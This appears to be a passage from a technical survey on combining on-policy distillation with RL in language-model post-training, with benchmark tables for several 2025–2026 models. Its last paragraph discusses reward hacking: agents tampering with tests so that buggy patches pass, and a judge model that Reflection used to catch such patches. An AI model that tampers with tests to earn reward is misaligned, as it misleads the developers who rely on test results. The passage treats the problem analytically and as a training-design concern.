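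Some models have been trained with RL without being fine-tuned first. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving at reasoning this way, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the developers alternated between fine-tuning and RL for its successor, DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned the base model on written reasoning, partly from R1-Zero, then trained it with GRPO, an RL algorithm. Next, they returned to the original base model, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and applied GRPO again. Restarting discarded the earlier changes to the weights, so what the model had learned carried over only through the new examples.

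A fine-tuned model's score may not reflect how good a starting point it is for RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes rewriting the reasoning in the conversational SFT data to make it shorter and less formulaic. The model trained on the rewritten data scored the same on Reflection's conversation test as the one trained on the original data, but it improved much faster under the same RL recipe.

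### Distillation before RL

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter agent for consumer hardware. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes three stages of post-training:

1. SFT starts from a model that has already seen tool-use trajectories, and its target is a mixture of synthetic and human demonstrations. The developers trained for only about one pass over each dataset, partly to keep the model's output varied.
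2. On-policy distillation starts from the fine-tuned model. Its target is the policy of Muse Spark, Meta's much more capable model, at the histories the student reaches.
3. RL starts from the distilled model and uses rewards from verifiers, reward models and task success.

The developers also used rejection sampling, with many checkpoints from Muse Spark's own RL runs as teachers. They kept trajectories with a reward above a threshold and favoured those from later, improved checkpoints.

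Meta's developers say that the distillation stage consistently improved the results of later RL, and that their recipe beat RL alone for a model of this size. They give no figures for either claim, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Distilling before RL still makes sense for a developer with a strong teacher, because in Qwen3's comparison distillation used a tenth as much compute as RL.

### Distillation after RL

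GLM-5's developers put distillation last. After SFT, they ran RL on reasoning problems, then on agent tasks such as programming and search, and then on general qualities such as factual accuracy and writing style. Each stage started from the previous stage's model and could damage what the model had learned earlier.

The final stage is meant to repair this damage. The student is the model after all the RL, and the teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages. Each teacher scores the student's attempts at prompts from that teacher's training set, and the usual difference between teacher and student log-probabilities replaces GRPO's advantage. The student makes only one attempt per prompt because this method doesn't need a group average. *GLM-5* describes how the stage works but doesn't compare the model with and without it.

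### Merging specialist teachers

Developers can avoid a long chain of RL stages by training a separate specialist for each domain and then distilling them into one student. The student attempts each prompt, and the specialist for that domain scores the attempt. The student is therefore trained to match the coding specialist's policy on coding tasks, the search specialist's policy on search tasks, and so on.

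Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after merging, of which these are a selection:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
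| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student closed most of the gap with the software specialist but less than a third of the gap with the web-research teacher. Its score fell in creative writing, where the best available teacher was the student itself before merging. Xiaomi's default method also adds an ordinary RL advantage to the teacher's scores, so the gains may not come from the teachers alone.

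Other developers have adopted variants of the method. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation entirely replaced the mixed RL stage of the previous model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers in that pipeline. *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven specialists into a student that started from the general SFT model, with verifier rewards switched off. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists. Only one teacher scores each attempt, so adding teachers doesn't increase the compute needed for scoring, although the developer still has to train and store them. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for semiconductor engineering, used four specialists trained by SFT alone, and its pipeline has no RL stage.

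Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in November 2026, merges only two teachers, an agentic expert and an alignment expert. The first was trained on about a million tasks with checkable answers, and the second on helpfulness, safety and conversation. Both went through a short SFT phase and then RL. To make the student, Reflection started from the model before post-training, fine-tuned it on both experts' SFT data and new samples from the experts, and then distilled the experts into it without any reward. SFT alone didn't recover the performance of both experts, which is some evidence that the distillation stage was necessary.

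For some kinds of task, including instruction following and long documents, each attempt is scored by one of two Beam experts, chosen at random with equal probability. As with the teacher that had seen the answer, the student's best match under the reverse KL is the geometric mean of the two policies, rescaled to add up to 1. Behaviour that either expert avoids therefore becomes rare in the student. For example, if one expert asks a clarifying question half of the time and the other does so once in a thousand attempts, the merged student asks about 3% of the time. SFT on equal numbers of samples from each expert would instead train it towards 25%.

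Merging can also favour some domains over others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) attributes this imbalance to differences in response length, differences in how far the student is from each teacher, and outdated scores. If every token has equal weight, and half the prompts lead to 20,000-token coding attempts and half to 500-token chats, coding accounts for 98% of the loss.

### Merging compared with other routes

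The most controlled test of these routes comes from Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and used RL to train a specialist from it in each of three domains. They then tried six ways of getting all three abilities into one model. The table shows how much of the gap between the fine-tuned model and each specialist the combined model closed:

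| Route | Maths | Instruction following | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| RL on all domains at once | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' attempts | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

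Distillation gave the most even results, but its lead over mixed RL is uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, the distilled model resolved 50.4% of issues and the mixed RL model 48.8%, a difference of eight issues in a single evaluation. Distillation leveled off after 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in instruction following and software, while mixed RL used 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. The distillation figure excludes the roughly 500,000 attempts used to train the specialists. Distillation also lets separate teams develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart.

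When Ma and colleagues ran RL on one domain after another, maths accuracy fell during the software stage. Reflection saw no such decline in Beam's agentic expert. The model trained only on maths, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of its RL run, then only on software engineering for a while. In both periods, its scores held steady in the domains it wasn't training on. Beam is far larger than Ma and colleagues' model, and the contrast suggests that training domains in sequence isn't always harmful.

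The specialists' origin mattered more than their strength. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with a stronger 235-billion-parameter model, the student scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, down from 65.3% with the original specialist and below the 54.5% it scored before merging. The KL divergence between student and teacher started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. A version of the training that compared the two models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens scored below 1%. Muse Glimmer did learn from a much stronger teacher, Muse Spark, perhaps because it had learned to predict Muse Spark's token probabilities during pretraining.

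Merging can also be repeated. Ma and colleagues used RL to train new maths and instruction-following specialists from the merged model, then distilled the specialists back into it. The merged model had closed 94% of the original gap on average, and repeating the process raised this to 99%.

A merged model may not be able to use its abilities together. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* tested merged students on tasks that need two abilities at once, such as programming with very long inputs. They scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers, even though merging had improved the separate abilities on average. On maths problems beyond the training range, the merged students scored 11.2 points below the base model, a smaller drop than the mixed-RL models' 15.7 points. Broader training data combined with a more capable teacher removed the loss.

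Some developers also merge the specialists' weights. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does this to create the student, then distils from the same specialists. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) skips gradient training and calculates each layer of the merged model from data recorded while the specialists process their own successful answers. Using text written by the student didn't improve this calculation. Both methods need specialists that share a base model.

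### Distilling a trained agent into its original checkpoint

A developer with only one specialist can use distillation to limit forgetting. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 64,888 simulated office and programming environments in which a simulated user can change files and requirements while the agent works. They trained Qwen models directly by fine-tuning them on 17,312 filtered trajectories and then applying GRPO in 2,873 environments. Average scores on six agent benchmarks rose by 8.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 27-billion and 4.1 for the 35-billion. The ablations vary the training data, so they don't show how much RL added to SFT.

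The alternative route uses the trained model as the teacher and the original checkpoint as the student. The student works in the environments, and training minimises the forward KL to the teacher at the histories the student reaches. Zou and colleagues compared such a student with its SFT teacher. On ClawEval, the student gained 4.5 points over the original checkpoint in pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all three attempts. This was about 80% of the teacher's gain. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, the student stayed close to the original checkpoint and scored 4.54 points above the teacher.

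A student that had simply moved 80% of the way towards its teacher would probably have lost most of what the teacher lost, so the result favours distillation. But 4.54 points is only about nine of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, and one science test is weak evidence about other abilities. The comparison also doesn't show whether distilling from the model after RL would work as well.

### Shifting from teacher to reward during training

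Tan and colleagues combine distillation and RL in one stage. In their method, ATOD, the advantage of token $i$ in turn $t$ is

$$A_i = \kappa\,w_t\,\delta_i + \rho\,A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the usual distillation score for the token and $A^{\text{GRPO}}$ is the advantage of the whole attempt. During training, $\kappa$ falls steadily to a small positive value while $\rho$ rises. The student first learns mainly from the teacher and later mainly from the reward.

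The weight $w_t$ is $1-(1-d_t)(1-u_t)$, where $d_t$ measures how much the student and teacher disagree on the turn and $u_t$ measures how uncertain the student is. Both are scaled from 0 to 1 within the attempt. A turn with little disagreement ($d_t = 0.2$) but high uncertainty ($u_t = 0.8$) still gets a weight of 0.84.

The figures are average success rates in percent on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. The two smaller students had a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO, and the largest had a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

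| Student | Before training | GRPO | Distillation | ATOD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.7 | 33.2 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 68.9 |
| 1.7B | 15.6 | 40.3 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| 4B | 19.2 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.9 |

On average, ATOD beat distillation by 4.16 points, GRPO by 23.62 and the teachers by 2.16. The lead over GRPO comes almost entirely from the two smaller students, and for the 4-billion-parameter student it is only 2.1 points. That student did better in WebShop with GRPO alone (82.0%) than with ATOD (78.9%). ATOD's students beat their teachers in ALFWorld and WebShop but not on the search questions.

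The ablations support a gradual shift, though less strongly than their averages suggest. With $\kappa$ and $\rho$ fixed, average success in ALFWorld and WebShop fell from 83.9% to 74.1%. Nearly two thirds of that drop came from the smallest student in WebShop, which fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. The scores in these two environments are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 test attempts, which would give it a margin of error of about 7 points. Tan and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student in ALFWorld with 80 steps of distillation followed by 80 steps of GRPO, and it stayed below ATOD.

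Shifting weight to the reward also gives the verifier's mistakes more influence. In the bug-fixing example, the teacher scores tampering after a blind edit at −2.12, while GRPO gives it +1.22 when two attempts out of five pass. With equal weights the total is −0.90, so training discourages tampering. If $\kappa$ falls to 0.2 while $\rho$ is 1, the total becomes +0.80 and training encourages it. A pipeline that ends with RL alone has no teacher score to offset the verifier's mistakes. In Beam's agentic expert, Reflection addressed this by using a judge model to inspect the patches that passed their tests. A patch that the judge flagged as reward hacking received no more reward than a failed attempt, and the developers updated the judge's instructions as the agent found new ways to hack the reward.
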